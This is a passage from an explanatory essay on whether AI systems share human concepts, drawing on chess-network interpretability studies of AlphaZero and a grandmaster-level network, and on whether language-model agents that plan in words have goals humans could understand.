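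The broader idea is that a model trained on human text will keep human concepts, even where nobody has written its goals in a file. Recent mathematics by AI gives this some support. The proof in Yuen's field built on Yuen's own paper, and experts could rework the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Neither would have been likely if the AI had invented its own mathematics.

An AI can also develop human concepts without learning from human text. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. Presumably people and AlphaZero share some ideas because those ideas help to win at chess. A superintelligence would face many of the same practical problems as people, so it might share concepts such as price, promise and ownership however it had learned.

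The overlap may shrink as a system gets better, however. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which produce its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may still contain the concepts in a form that the tests missed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network uses human concepts in every layer.

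Schut and colleagues found a smaller difference in AlphaZero. They counted how many independent directions its network needed to represent human games and AlphaZero's own games, as a rough measure of the number of concepts in each. In one late layer, the network needed 7,857 directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. These totals don't show how many directions the two sets of games share.

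Chess networks are a limited guide to language models, which learn from text full of human goals and explanations. That training is a fairly strong reason to think humans could understand the goals of agents like those of 2026, which plan largely in words. The argument would be weaker for a superintelligence that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did. Such a system might still use English with people, but it would have no obvious reason to plan in English unless its developers required it.
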